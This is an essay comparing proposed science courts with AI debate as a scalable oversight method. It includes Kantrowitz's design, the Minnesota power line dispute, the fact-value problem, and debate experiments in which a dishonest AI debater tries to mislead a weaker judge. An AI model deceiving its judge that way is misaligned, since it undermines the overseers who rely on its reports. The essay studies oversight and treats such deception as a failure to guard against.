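# What failed science courts teach about AI debate as oversight

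## How a science court and an AI debate are meant to work

A science court is a proposed tribunal in which expert advocates argue a disputed scientific fact before judges who are also scientists. The judges publish their findings but don't recommend policy. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the idea in 1967, and a White House task force developed it into a detailed procedure in 1976. AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides which is right. Researchers at OpenAI described it in 2018 and compared it with legal argument at several points.

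A science court and an AI debate are both meant to help someone who must act on a technical question they cannot settle alone, when the experts they might ask disagree. The law professor Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, attributed part of the difficulty to timing. Scientists treat a hypothesis as provisionally verified until someone refutes it, and they can wait indefinitely for a better one. A legislature deciding whether to ban a food additive cannot wait indefinitely, because if the additive causes cancer, delay may mean more cases and may make an eventual ban more disruptive for businesses that have come to rely on it. Counting the experts on each side does not help much either. The sociologist Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalled that the *New York Times* carried an advertisement listing hundreds of scientists against nuclear power one day, and one listing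 hundreds in favour on another.

The developer of a very capable AI system is in a similar position to the legislature, except that the expert is also the thing that needs supervising. Scalable oversight refers to ways of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check themselves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as mainly a matter of giving accurate feedback during training, because people steer an AI system by rewarding good behaviour and cannot do that reliably once they can no longer tell good work from bad.

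### Kantrowitz's principles

Kantrowitz was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, which combine unsettled science with a moral or political choice and which governments often face before scientists have reached agreement. The usual source of advice was a committee of eminent scientists. Kantrowitz distrusted such committees because their members often arrived with their minds made up and seldom had to answer to the public, as Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, a legal scholar's history of the proposal, recounts. In their place Kantrowitz wanted an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" that would follow three principles:

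1. Separate the scientific part of the question from the moral and political part.
2. Separate the judge from the advocate.
3. Publish the result.

Mazur, who arrived at much the same scheme independently in 1973, illustrated the first principle with radiation. Scientists may be specially qualified to say whether a given dose would cause a given number of cancers in a population, but not whether the electricity is worth that many cancers. The reason for the second principle is that someone whose job is to argue for one answer lacks the detachment to choose among several. Publication makes the judges accountable and lets others reuse their reasoning when a similar question comes up.

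In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination, so that the advocate for each position could question the other side and expose the weak points in its case. He also wanted a standing group of distinguished people who would devote themselves to scientific judgment. In Jurs's reading, this change turned a temporary advisory panel into a true court. The name "science court", which Kantrowitz never liked, came from a mocking article by the journalist Daniel Greenberg in February 1976.

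Martin defended borrowing from lawyers, despite their reputation among scientists, because two learned discussions of the same issue can reach opposite results without answering each other's arguments, and in print this happens often. Cross-examination forces the two experts to address the question in the same terms and in the same room. Kantrowitz eventually made this a general rule, quoted in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field 2000), that a scientist who speaks to the public or to officials on facts that bear on policy should be ready to answer questions in public, including questions from expert adversaries.

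### The Task Force procedure

Early in 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea, chaired by Kantrowitz and with Mazur as a member. Its interim report, published in the journal *Science* that August, proposed testing the idea in a series of trial cases on real policy issues and suggested that the National Science Foundation pay for the first case.

A case would begin with the choice of an issue the government had to decide, which then had to be restated as a question of fact. Martin's example was saccharin, the artificial sweetener. The court could ask whether saccharin causes cancer in human beings, to what degree and under what circumstances, but not whether the government should ban it.

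The court would next choose the advocates, whom the Task Force called case managers. It would invite interested groups to propose how they would argue each side, then pick among them by "processes similar to those used in selecting contractors for other purposes." The advocates would therefore normally believe the position they argued. A referee would keep order and administer the rules. The Task Force suggested a scientist for this job, advised by a lawyer, so that the scientific community would keep full responsibility for the procedure.

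The court would have at least three judges, all established experts in fields adjacent to the dispute. This was a compromise, because researchers in the disputed field would follow the evidence best but most would already have a view. Scientists in adjacent fields could follow most of the evidence and had less to defend.

Before any hearing, each case manager would submit a list of factual statements with supporting documents, and the judges would check the statements for hidden value judgments. Each side would then say which of its opponent's statements it accepted and which it challenged. Much of the referee's work was getting the two sides to word their claims so that evidence could count against them. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, give the example of an advocate who asserts that ionizing radiation "probably increases all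 forms of cancer in humans." No judge can rule on that, because nobody has said how likely an effect must be to count as probable. A claim that names a dose, a type of cancer and a comparison group is far easier to assess. Even then, an advocate can use the word "significantly" to obscure the evidence, because a result that just misses the usual statistical threshold doesn't count as significant even though it points fairly clearly to an effect.

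Statements that both sides accepted went straight into the record. Mazur thought this was the Task Force's most important addition to the earlier schemes, because the court would have produced something useful before anyone argued in front of a judge.

Only the challenged statements would go to a public hearing. Each side would present its evidence, and each case manager could cross-examine the other's positions. Field found the report unclear on how closely the hearing would resemble a trial, and Martin expected something fairly informal, perhaps even in writing.

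The judges would then publish a report in which unchallenged statements would stand. They would rule for one side on some of the disputed statements, and say of the rest that existing knowledge gave no basis for a ruling. They could also suggest research that might provide one. In the saccharin case, both sides might accept the results of an experiment on rats but disagree about whether those results apply to people. The judges might rule on that question and still find that nobody had the data to estimate the risk from a daily cup of sweetened coffee.

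"We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth," the Task Force wrote. It promised only a defensible and credible technical basis for decisions that could not wait. Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, likewise held that any conclusion of the court would be valid only until new evidence arose. The plan lost its political backing within months and never had a full trial, but it was complete on paper, so it can be compared part by part with the much later design for AI debate.

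### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They began with the ways people can teach a machine what they want. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the behaviour for the machine to imitate. For others, such as a robot's backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance. For still others, the person cannot even judge the result, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw. But the alleged flaw might not be real, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply. The two systems debate by continuing this exchange.

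The rules of the basic game are short:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximizes its chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions for choosing a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest, for example, choosing whoever said the most useful true thing.

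"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. The first debater proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If the debate ended when the judge felt sure, it would have stopped after the second statement, because the judge had forgotten about the passport.

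The debaters follow a single line of argument down to a point that the judge can assess, rather than listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. A debater that changes its answer halfway ("no, Hawaii") loses. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. In competitive debating between people, the convention is nearly the reverse, and a speaker who leaves an argument unanswered is penalized. Irving and colleagues need their rule because it lets a short exchange stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments, an idea they support with a proof from complexity theory.

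The game differs from a courtroom in two more ways. The debaters choose what to argue, so neither has to defend the false side, although most experiments do assign sides to test whether the honest one wins. A debater may also argue that the question cannot be settled, which is the closest the game comes to the science court's third kind of finding. The judge should reward this argument only if the debater can defend it against attack, since otherwise "nobody knows" would be a safe answer to every question.

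### From decisions to behaviour

AI debate uses the judge's decision to train the model, a step with no counterpart in the science court. A modern AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to produce any given output. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. In AI debate the judge's decision is the score, so the model comes to produce more of whatever tends to win, whether that is honest statements or some other quality, such as a confident tone.

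Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters through self-play, the method DeepMind's programs used to master Go and chess. A model trains against copies of itself, so it always faces an opponent of its own strength. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would approach an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy, and that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Seven years later, Buhl and colleagues treated these hopes as claims that a developer would have to defend with evidence that training had come close to equilibrium, that a system at equilibrium gives mostly honest answers, and that the human judgments behind the rewards favour correct answers reliably enough.

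People cannot judge every debate that training requires. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested training another model to predict the human judge's decisions and letting it decide most of the debates. This model could be weaker than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers could check it by comparing its decisions with a person's on the same debates. Irving and colleagues also pointed out that, once training is over, the system can state its answer without holding a debate.

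### How researchers test it

To find out whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong, and takes questions from the judge. The judge is roughly in the position of a minister with a single scientific adviser. In most such experiments, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several of these studies, with human and AI judges, and reports that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. That is encouraging, but an adviser told to argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the stronger model gives its own answer instead, and the test is whether a critic's view of that answer helps a weaker judge score it.

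It is harder to arrange for a judge who is weaker than the debaters. In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people at most things, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, using a gap in knowledge to stand in for a gap in ability. In their one machine experiment, two debating programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters chose to reveal, one per turn. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when it saw six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

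In that experiment, the dishonest debater had to announce its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. When Irving and colleagues dropped this requirement and counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar, the honest debater's share of wins at six pixels fell to 74.4%. A liar does better when it can adjust its story during the debate. In the science court, the Task Force's written statements of fact guard against this because they are fixed before the hearing.

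An experiment like this has an information gap, meaning that the debaters can read evidence hidden from the judge. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, so the debate supplied data the judge could trust. Supervising a system that reasons better than its supervisor can instead involve a capability gap, in which the judge sees the same evidence as the debaters but reasons less well and may fail to follow it. Researchers can create this gap by keeping the debaters fixed and varying the strength of the judge, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does.

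*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the information gap a poor proxy for the capability gap, partly because a sophisticated lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject. Buhl and colleagues surveyed the experiments in 2025 and found that debate had improved judges' accuracy where there was an information gap, but not where there was little or none. A science court would have had a mild capability gap, because its judges would have seen all the evidence but been somewhat worse than the advocates at making sense of it.

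### The two designs side by side

| Part | Science court (1976 procedure) | AI debate (2018 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A disputed fact behind a pending public decision | Any question put to the system, including what to do |
| Advocates | Experts, normally committed to their side | Two AI systems, free to choose their answers |
| Exchange | Written statements, then a public hearing on the disputed ones | Short alternating statements on one line of argument |
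| Judge | Scientists from neighbouring fields | A person, or a model that predicts the person's decisions |
| Verdict | Accepted facts, rulings on disputed facts, and gaps in knowledge | One winner |
| Use | Informs a decision that others make | Becomes a reward in training |

Both designs assume that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is free to attack it. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. Kantrowitz relied on the same assumption when he counted on cross-examination to expose the weaknesses in scientific claims.

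But a science court relies less on this assumption than AI debate does, and a weak version of it is enough. If the two sides' attacks show that neither can support its claim, the judges can say so without naming a winner, and the public is better informed than before. In the debate game, one side wins every round, and the method works as intended only if honesty is the better strategy over many rounds.

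That long run is the main difference between a science court and AI debate. A science court would deliver one public verdict on one question, with the evidence attached, to officials who would weigh it along with their other concerns. A mistaken verdict would misinform one decision until somebody produced better evidence. AI debate produces a great many verdicts, and most pass from a model to a training algorithm without a human reading them. Random mistakes will tend to cancel out over so many rounds, but a mistake that recurs in a predictable direction won't, because each repetition rewards the debater that benefits from it.

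Researchers can also run thousands of debates on questions whose answers they already know, count how often the judge is right, then change one rule and count again. Irving and colleagues thought that better understanding when legal arguments reach the truth, and when they fail to, would help people design debates for machines. The science court's backers also wanted that kind of evidence and hoped to get it from a handful of trial cases.

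## Why the science court was never fully tried

Kantrowitz presented his idea to a House subcommittee in March 1967 and then in *Science*, but for several years almost nobody took it up. A few people had similar ideas. Jurs mentions the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who in 1972 recommended adversary procedures for "trans-scientific" questions, which science alone cannot settle, and Scott Whitney, who in 1973 proposed a special court for environmental cases. Mazur was circulating his own plan for a trial in 1974 when he learned of Kantrowitz's.

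### Leesburg and the White House

The idea moved quickly once Kantrowitz began using his connections. Mazur, who thought him the best-connected entrepreneur he had ever known, recalled that Kantrowitz got the Ford administration to set up the Task Force and found Mazur a seat on it, although no other member had heard of him. Kantrowitz then persuaded the editor of *Science* to print the interim report without peer review, even though the plan was meant to open scientists' claims to attack. The *New York Times* had already run a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes, and critics soon wrote of a "supreme court" of science.

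In September 1976, about 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, administrators and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the report. The National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department and the American Association for the Advancement of Science sponsored the meeting. Some critics asked whether a little-known scientist could ever contradict the court once it had ruled. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the most celebrated critic, ended up endorsing a trial. It is unclear how many others changed their minds. Kantrowitz reported a general endorsement with notable exceptions, and the reporter for *BioScience* thought the opponents were a clear minority, but *Nature*'s reporter heard a "mélange of speculation" that settled nothing. The Task Force still intended to run a test case, and Kantrowitz said it lacked only the Foundation's money.

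Funding for a test seemed likely by January 1977. Both candidates in the 1976 presidential election had endorsed the principle. On 2 January the *New York Times* reported that 28 scientific leaders supported a test, and two weeks later *Business Week* reported that the Foundation was preparing to accept bids. Jurs counts 28 organizations, but the headline Jurs cites uses the word "leaders", and Mazur also remembers the support as coming from the leaders of the major scientific societies. It is safer to attribute the support to the leaders, because a society's president can sign a statement that its members have never discussed. Supporting an experiment also did not commit the leaders to thinking that a science court would work. Mazur wanted the experiment but was agnostic about the court.

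Jimmy Carter took office on 20 January, and the plan lapsed without any announcement. According to Mazur, the new White House had other priorities but was not hostile to the plan. Field reports that Kantrowitz found it easy to get promises from presidential campaigns but impossible to interest elected officials in something that would limit their freedom to state the facts as they liked. Either explanation fits what happened. A campaign can easily promise to try a new procedure, and an incoming administration has little reason to spend effort on its predecessor's committee, so the plan could have lapsed without anyone deciding to end it.

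### The Minnesota power line

A state governor came closest to giving the science court a full trial. In 1973 two electric cooperatives announced plans for a coal-fired power station in North Dakota and a 400-kilovolt line from it into Minnesota. About 170 miles of the line would cross Minnesota, on towers up to 180 feet high. *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a November 1978 news page in Physics Today that also covers the power line, reports that federal agencies refused to let the line follow interstate highways because it would be "unsightly", and that state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The cooperatives then proposed to run it diagonally across farmers' fields.

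Tripp (1980), one of the farmers' leaders, gives their side in *Farmers Topple Towers*. She and her husband worked 200 acres in Stearns County, and she complained that the state had certified the need for the line before the farmers knew what was happening. The chronology in *Minnesota Powerline Construction Oral History Project* (Schrom and Nelson, 1981) gives her complaint some support, since the state approved a corridor for the line in October 1975 and certified the need for the line only the following April.

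Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976, in the middle of the quarrel. His staff concluded from legislative hearings that the farmers wanted more money for land taken out of production, doubted that the cooperatives had followed the law in choosing the route, and feared for their health. The staff thought that the courts and the legislature could deal with the first two complaints. Perpich publicly proposed a science court for the health and safety questions in March 1977. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation said they were willing to pay for it.

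That month a mediator, a vice-president of the American Arbitration Association, held a first session with both sides, which ended in an impasse. As Tripp remembered the terms on offer, the court would discuss health and safety and have no legal power. Construction would continue while the court sat, and the farmers would have to stop protesting.

The cooperatives, like Perpich, wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to also consider whether anyone needed the line, whether it could go elsewhere, what it would do to farming, and whether the cooperatives should be able to use eminent domain, the power to take private land for a public purpose. They also wanted the governor as judge instead of a panel of scientists. This was close to the opposite of Kantrowitz's design, since a politician would have decided the scientific and moral questions together. But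 it made sense for the farmers, because a governor could act on what he heard, and they could vote against him if he didn't.

While the two sides negotiated over the science court, the ordinary courts dealt with the legal challenges to the line. Three district judges halted work in March 1977 and ruled for the cooperatives in July, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the project in September. Construction began on 1 November.

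On 15 December the line's opponents agreed to demand a science court after all, but five days later they made their support conditional on a construction moratorium. Tripp writes that the cooperatives refused. In January Perpich authorized up to 175 state troopers to control the protests, and in the spring he rejected both the wider agenda and the role of judge. The line went into commercial service in August 1979. MNopedia, an online encyclopedia of Minnesota, reports that vandals toppled sixteen towers and shot out at least 9,500 insulators.

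*Physics Today* attributed the breakdown to the court's scope and the choice of judge, while Tripp blamed the refusal of a moratorium. Both explanations are consistent with the dates. The moratorium mattered because protest was the farmers' remaining way to delay the line. Without a moratorium, they would have given up protesting in return for a finding with no legal force, and the towers might have been built before the judges reported. The cooperatives had little reason to agree to a delay, because they had won in court and their project was already far over budget. Its estimated cost rose from $537 million in 1973 to over $1.2 billion in 1979, according to GAO's *Coal Creek* (1979), an audit for Congress.

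No court met, as *Physics Today*, Jurs and Tripp all make clear, although contemporaries sometimes called the episode a test of the science court. *Physics Today* itself did, and an engineering magazine titled a 1979 article "The Science Court Tested".

### What the farmers were refusing

In August 1978, physicist Barry Casper and political scientist Paul Wellstone (later a US senator), both of Carleton College in Minnesota, published their interpretation of the affair. They interviewed protesting farmers and concluded that health had never been the main grievance. The farmers talked about health partly because procedures such as environmental impact statements let them raise it, and partly because an uncertain danger is useful for organizing a protest. They chiefly resented "the sacrifice of their land without their consent" for a need they did not believe in. A science court would have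 considered what the farmers saw as side issues. Casper and Wellstone wanted a much broader adversary forum.

Casper was not neutral. He had attacked the Task Force's design in *Science* in 1976, and in 1978 he ran for lieutenant governor alongside Tripp and won 20% of the primary vote. Perpich's assistant Ronnie Brooks maintained that health and safety were "by far, the major issues voiced". But Ed Schrom, a state senator and farmer, supported Casper and Wellstone's account even though he defended the line. He told Nelson in February 1978 that the anger in Stearns County came from a change of route. Officials had moved the line out of a valley where farmers irrigated and onto better farmland to the north after influential people objected, including the state's commissioner of agriculture. The farmers there concluded that if others could refuse the line, so could they, and no finding about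 electric fields would have resolved that grievance.

Schrom also thought the farmers no longer believed in the health hazard, because otherwise they would have accepted the court. This doesn't follow, since they had offered to accept it with a moratorium on construction while the judges deliberated, and anyone who sincerely feared the power line would have good reason to want that.

Kantrowitz replied to Casper and Wellstone that he had no objection to a broader forum, as long as a science court handled only the factual part. But in Minnesota the rest of the dispute belonged to the courts and the legislature, where the farmers had made no progress. Kantrowitz told *Physics Today* that the real problem was that the governor could not compel anyone to take part. Tripp spoke at a meeting of the American Bar Association's technology section in August 1978, and by her account most of those present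 thought nearly the opposite, that the science court would not work because the authorities imposed it on people.

### Kantrowitz's successes

Kantrowitz could point to a case in which the convener did have the power. In spring 1977 the federal energy agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy had to decide which unconventional designs for a fusion reactor deserved more research. Ordinary peer review would have taken too long, so officials borrowed from the science court. Each of eleven designs had advocates, usually people who had helped develop it, and critics assigned to find its crucial weaknesses. An evaluation panel of plasma physicists, reactor experts and a representative of the utility industry then scored each design on its physics, its technology and its desirability as a reactor.

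James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased. He valued the scores because they forced the panel to make hard judgments, though he thought critically examining individual issues mattered more than the totals. Some critics had not understood their role or taken it seriously. Others changed sides when the advocates produced convincing evidence, whereas a debater who did so halfway through the 2018 game would lose. Decker approved of these changes and saw them as the behaviour of scientists rather than lawyers.

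The exercise shows that scientists will go through an adversary review when the agency that pays for their research organizes it. But it was only loosely a science court. The panel included specialists in the field under review, which the Task Force had wanted to avoid, and its task was to rate research proposals for an agency rather than settle a public dispute.

Kantrowitz's other success involved no hearing. Early in 1977 the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* proposed a science court on routine x-ray screening for breast cancer, which was in dispute for women under 50. According to the editor, the possibility of a hearing was enough to make the medical societies agree on guidelines. This is believable, since the prospect of a trial often leads people to settle. But it is evidence only about the threat of a hearing, which can produce agreement whether or not the hearing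 would have found the right answer.

Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, distinguished cases like these from Minnesota. Banks, who had written the state health department's study of the power line, concluded that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagreed, but not once the controversy had reached the public. This rule fits all three cases, though three is a small number to base a rule on. It counts against the original plan, because Kantrowitz had meant the court for questions that the public was fighting over.

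### Later proposals for expert courts

After 1980 the idea survived mainly among lawyers, who wanted expert judges for lawsuits. In 1981 William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg proposed that federal courts try complex cases before juries of college graduates, or before expert tribunals with no jury. At the end of the decade Troyen Brennan proposed a panel of experts for litigation over hazardous substances, but neither proposal made much progress.

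In 2010 Jurs proposed a permanent federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction for the most complex scientific and technological cases. He argued mainly from a change in the law of evidence. Until 1993, a federal judge deciding whether to admit an expert's testimony asked whether the relevant scientists generally accepted the method behind it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* the Supreme Court told judges to assess the method's reliability themselves, and a 1997 ruling made their assessments hard to overturn on appeal. Judges without scientific training were therefore doing work that scientists had once done for them. Jurs thought specialists would do it more accurately and consistently, and cited the bankruptcy courts and the federal appeals court for patents as successful specialized courts. His court would decide cases, whereas Kantrowitz's would only have published findings for others to use.

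### Why the idea was dropped

The federal trial ended for political reasons. By January 1977 it had prominent supporters and a likely source of money, and nothing happened to discredit it in the weeks before the new administration lost interest. The Minnesota attempt had money available but failed because the parties would not accept each other's terms.

The name "science court" also did the proposal some damage. Kantrowitz came to think he had been wrong to accept it, and Mazur thought it had caused trouble nearly from the start because it reminded people of the authorities who silenced Galileo. But a panel of eminent judges would have been accused of authoritarianism under any name. The biologist Barry Commoner saw the plan as an attempt to bring authoritarianism back to science.

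Critics also objected to the method itself. They doubted that anyone could separate facts from values or find neutral judges, and they thought adversaries would care more about winning than about the truth. A 1993 federal report, quoted by Field, concluded that the idea "withered on the vine" mainly because of doubts about separating facts from values. This is hard to accept as an explanation of what happened to the federal trial, because the 28 leaders gave their endorsement after the critics had made their case at Leesburg. It better explains why nobody revived the plan. Mazur's additional explanation was that by the 1990s the environmental movement had professional lobbyists in Washington, technical disputes looked more orderly, and policy analysts felt less need for a new institution, although he thought the disputes were resolved no better than before.

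We can't tell from this history whether a science court would have got its facts right, because nobody ran the full procedure or scored it against known answers. To refute the method, someone would have had to run it and find that its judges were often wrong, or no more accurate than the committees Kantrowitz wanted to replace. Even after a written exchange between experts on power lines in New York and a few university hearings, Mazur wrote in 1993 that "we still do not know" whether a science court would work as intended. But a public institution that cannot get the parties to take part has a serious defect, however good its judges are.

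Even the trial that the Task Force planned might not have shown whether a science court's findings were accurate. It was to use live policy issues, which had no agreed answer to compare with the judges' findings. A handful of such cases could have shown what a hearing cost, whether the two sides cooperated and whether officials found the result useful. To test accuracy, the organizers would have had to wait years for the science to settle, or use old disputes and find judges who didn't know the outcomes.

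Researchers testing AI debate avoid this problem because they already know the answers to their test questions. The debaters cannot refuse to appear or hold out for better terms, and researchers can easily replace a judge who happens to know the answer. An unfavourable result is then as informative as a favourable one. Buhl and colleagues, for example, found no benefit from debate where the information gap was small or absent. Nobody could ever establish a failure of this kind for the science court. The difficulty returns when developers use debate on questions that nobody can check, because they must then assume that a judge who did well on questions with known answers will do as well on these.

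## Who frames the question, and can fact be separated from value?

A science court could start work only after somebody had turned a public dispute into a list of factual questions. Critics attacked this step early. Shortly before the Leesburg meeting, Professor Earl Callen wrote to *Science* that separating facts from other issues would not be so easy. Jurs groups this letter with similar complaints by Casper and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, but the complaints differ, and some are easier to answer with the evidence than others.

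Casper's complaint was about who picks the questions. Casper asked whether that choice was independent of political and value judgments, and answered, "In general it is not." In Minnesota, judges who ruled only on health might have made no value judgment themselves, but they would have been following the cooperatives' agenda. Casper also thought that cleanly separating fact from value would be undesirable even if it were possible, because facts matter to a decision only alongside everything else that bears on it.

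Nelkin thought that fact could be separated from value in only some questions, and she doubted that those were worth a science court's time. Garfield (1989), in *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?*, quotes her view that separation might work for "issues that are clearly factual, involving simple measurement and little interpretation". Such issues, she said, cause little controversy, or existing procedures already deal with them.

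### Values inside factual questions

Weinberg's word "trans-science" covers two difficulties. Jurs uses it for the moral and political parts of an issue, on which scientists have no special authority. Mazur's 1973 article *Disputes Between Experts*, which set out his own plan for a tribunal, uses it for questions that look entirely factual but that science cannot in principle answer. His example is the effect of very low doses of radiation. Measuring it would take so many mice, and so much time, staff and equipment, that nobody is likely to try.

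Officials must still set a limit on the dose, and they may use a mathematical model to do it. Martin pointed out that such models often need values for quantities that nobody has measured. Choosing those values is a policy decision about how to proceed in ignorance, even though it looks like part of the calculation. Martin wanted experts to label every such assumption and explain how it affected the certainty of the answer.

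In *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, the philosopher Cranor (1993) examined this problem for chemicals that may cause cancer. Cranor conceded that people can separate fact from policy in many disputes. But someone who asks whether a chemical causes cancer in humans must first decide how to weigh studies that found an effect against studies that didn't, and how strong a result has to be before it counts. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Two people can call the same study positive or negative depending on the threshold they choose.

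The 5% convention suits research, where scientists mainly want to avoid accepting false claims. A health agency has more reason to fear the opposite mistake of clearing a chemical that makes people ill. Cranor compared the convention to the criminal law's "beyond a reasonable doubt" and expected scientist judges to apply it. They might correctly report that nobody can yet conclude that a chemical causes cancer in humans, and the public might take this to mean that it is safe. Because many laws leave a chemical on sale until an agency shows that it is risky, such a report would help the opponents of regulation.

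Cranor considered whether a court could avoid the problem by reporting only raw results, such as the number of tumours in each group of animals, and thought officials would find this nearly useless. That seems too pessimistic, because the court could instead say how strong the evidence is and let officials apply their own threshold. But the judges would have to avoid giving a yes or no, even though that is how everyone wants to ask the question.

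In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993), who studies how governments use science, objected to the two-sided contest itself. She argued that opponents with money or ideology at stake will attack each other's evidence, while people who negotiate tend to reach a shared interpretation. Her best example is a review of sulfites, which food producers used to prevent discoloration and which had caused severe allergic reactions and some deaths. An expert panel advising the Food and Drug Administration first recommended warning labels. After holding a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and researchers, the panel decided that labels would not protect people well enough and recommended banning sulfites in some foods, notably fresh produce on salad bars. It still considered them safe for the general population at permitted doses.

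An advocate for "safe" and an advocate for "unsafe" would each have had to defend a cruder position than that. Science court designs offered some protection against this. Mazur's 1973 plan let the judges find both sides wrong, and the Task Force's judges, ruling statement by statement, could have accepted "safe for most people" from one side and "dangerous for some asthmatics" from the other. But they could not have recommended the partial ban, which was a policy decision, and Jasanoff admired the panel largely for mediating over who deserved protection and at what cost.

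### Mazur's letters to the power-line experts

Mazur tested whether a referee could get factual claims out of hostile experts in a dispute over high-voltage lines in upstate New York. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, of the Veterans' Administration Hospital in Syracuse, were the leading scientific opponents of the lines. Four other experts had argued in hearings and in print that the lines' electromagnetic fields were not hazardous. Although the two sides had testified in the same hearings, they had almost no direct contact between 1974 and 1977, and nobody had asked them to compare their positions point by point.

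Mazur wrote to each expert as a nonpartisan, enclosed an article about the science court, and asked for help in drawing up a list of disputed facts. Most replied, some after reminders. Only Becker and Marino produced a list. It made three claims, which Mazur and colleagues print in full and which come to this:

1. Fields of extremely low frequency can cause biological effects in people.
2. The fields from high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
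3. Nobody can show that any effect likely to occur is harmless.

Most of the experts on the other side called the list vague and untestable, with good reason. "Biological effects" covers almost any change in the body, so refuting the first claim would require proving that the fields cannot cause any of them. The second claim gives no test for "likely", and the third requires proof that a hazard does not exist. Mazur compared this to an accusation that apple juice is harmful. Defenders of the juice could report only that they had looked for harm and found none, so a court could not reject the accusation outright. The court's report might then leave people suspicious of apple juice for no reason.

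Mazur passed the criticisms on, and Becker and Marino wrote a second list. They now predicted that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a specified 765-kilovolt line would be more likely than unexposed people to differ in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. For each, they named measures such as height, blood pressure or reaction time. A critic could refute the prediction by comparing exposed and unexposed populations and finding no more difference than chance would produce.

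Two of the four experts found the new list specific enough to disagree with. A third still found it "almost impossible to judge" and asked for the strength of the field, the period of exposure and a complete list of measurements, because otherwise Becker and Marino could always propose another measurement. The fourth did not comment. Mazur later recalled that the experts generally thought the list much improved, which is somewhat more favorable than their replies were. The letters also cleared up a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino had believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not affect the body at all, but that opponent, writing to Mazur, denied holding that view.

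Mazur stopped there, satisfied that a referee could isolate the factual issues. The experts who defended the line would not have gone on to a debate anyway, and one of them called the adversary approach "anti-science".

This is good evidence for the narrow claim that experts who dislike each other can produce testable statements in a live dispute, answering a referee who has no power over them. Marino and Becker co-authored the published account, though Mazur acted independently of them during the exchange. But the first list ended with hazard, while the second includes only the claim that exposed people will differ from others. Somebody else still has to decide whether a slightly slower reaction time counts as harm, and how much of it a community should put up with. Kantrowitz would have said that this is how separating fact from value ought to work. Nelkin could have replied that the testable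 question was further from what the neighbours of the line wanted to know.

### Love Canal and missile defence

Kantrowitz later ran a few similar hearings at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Dartmouth College. Their subjects included missile defence and Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where chemicals had leaked from an old waste dump. The hearings followed the etiquette of a college seminar, with a few added rules, such as a ban on discussing policy. Students, professors and members of the public attended, and most apparently found the hearings a valuable education.

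Mazur's sample question is whether the chemicals that leaked from Love Canal caused illness in the neighbouring population. People can ask this whatever they think the state owed the residents. But the evidence needed to establish "cause" can depend on the decision at hand. *Love Canal and the limits of scientific proof* describes scientists there as informing both officials' decisions about what to do for the residents and courts' decisions about liability and damages. An official might reasonably move a family out on evidence too weak to make a company pay. So even if everyone accepts the question, Cranor's problem returns when the judges decide how much evidence is enough.

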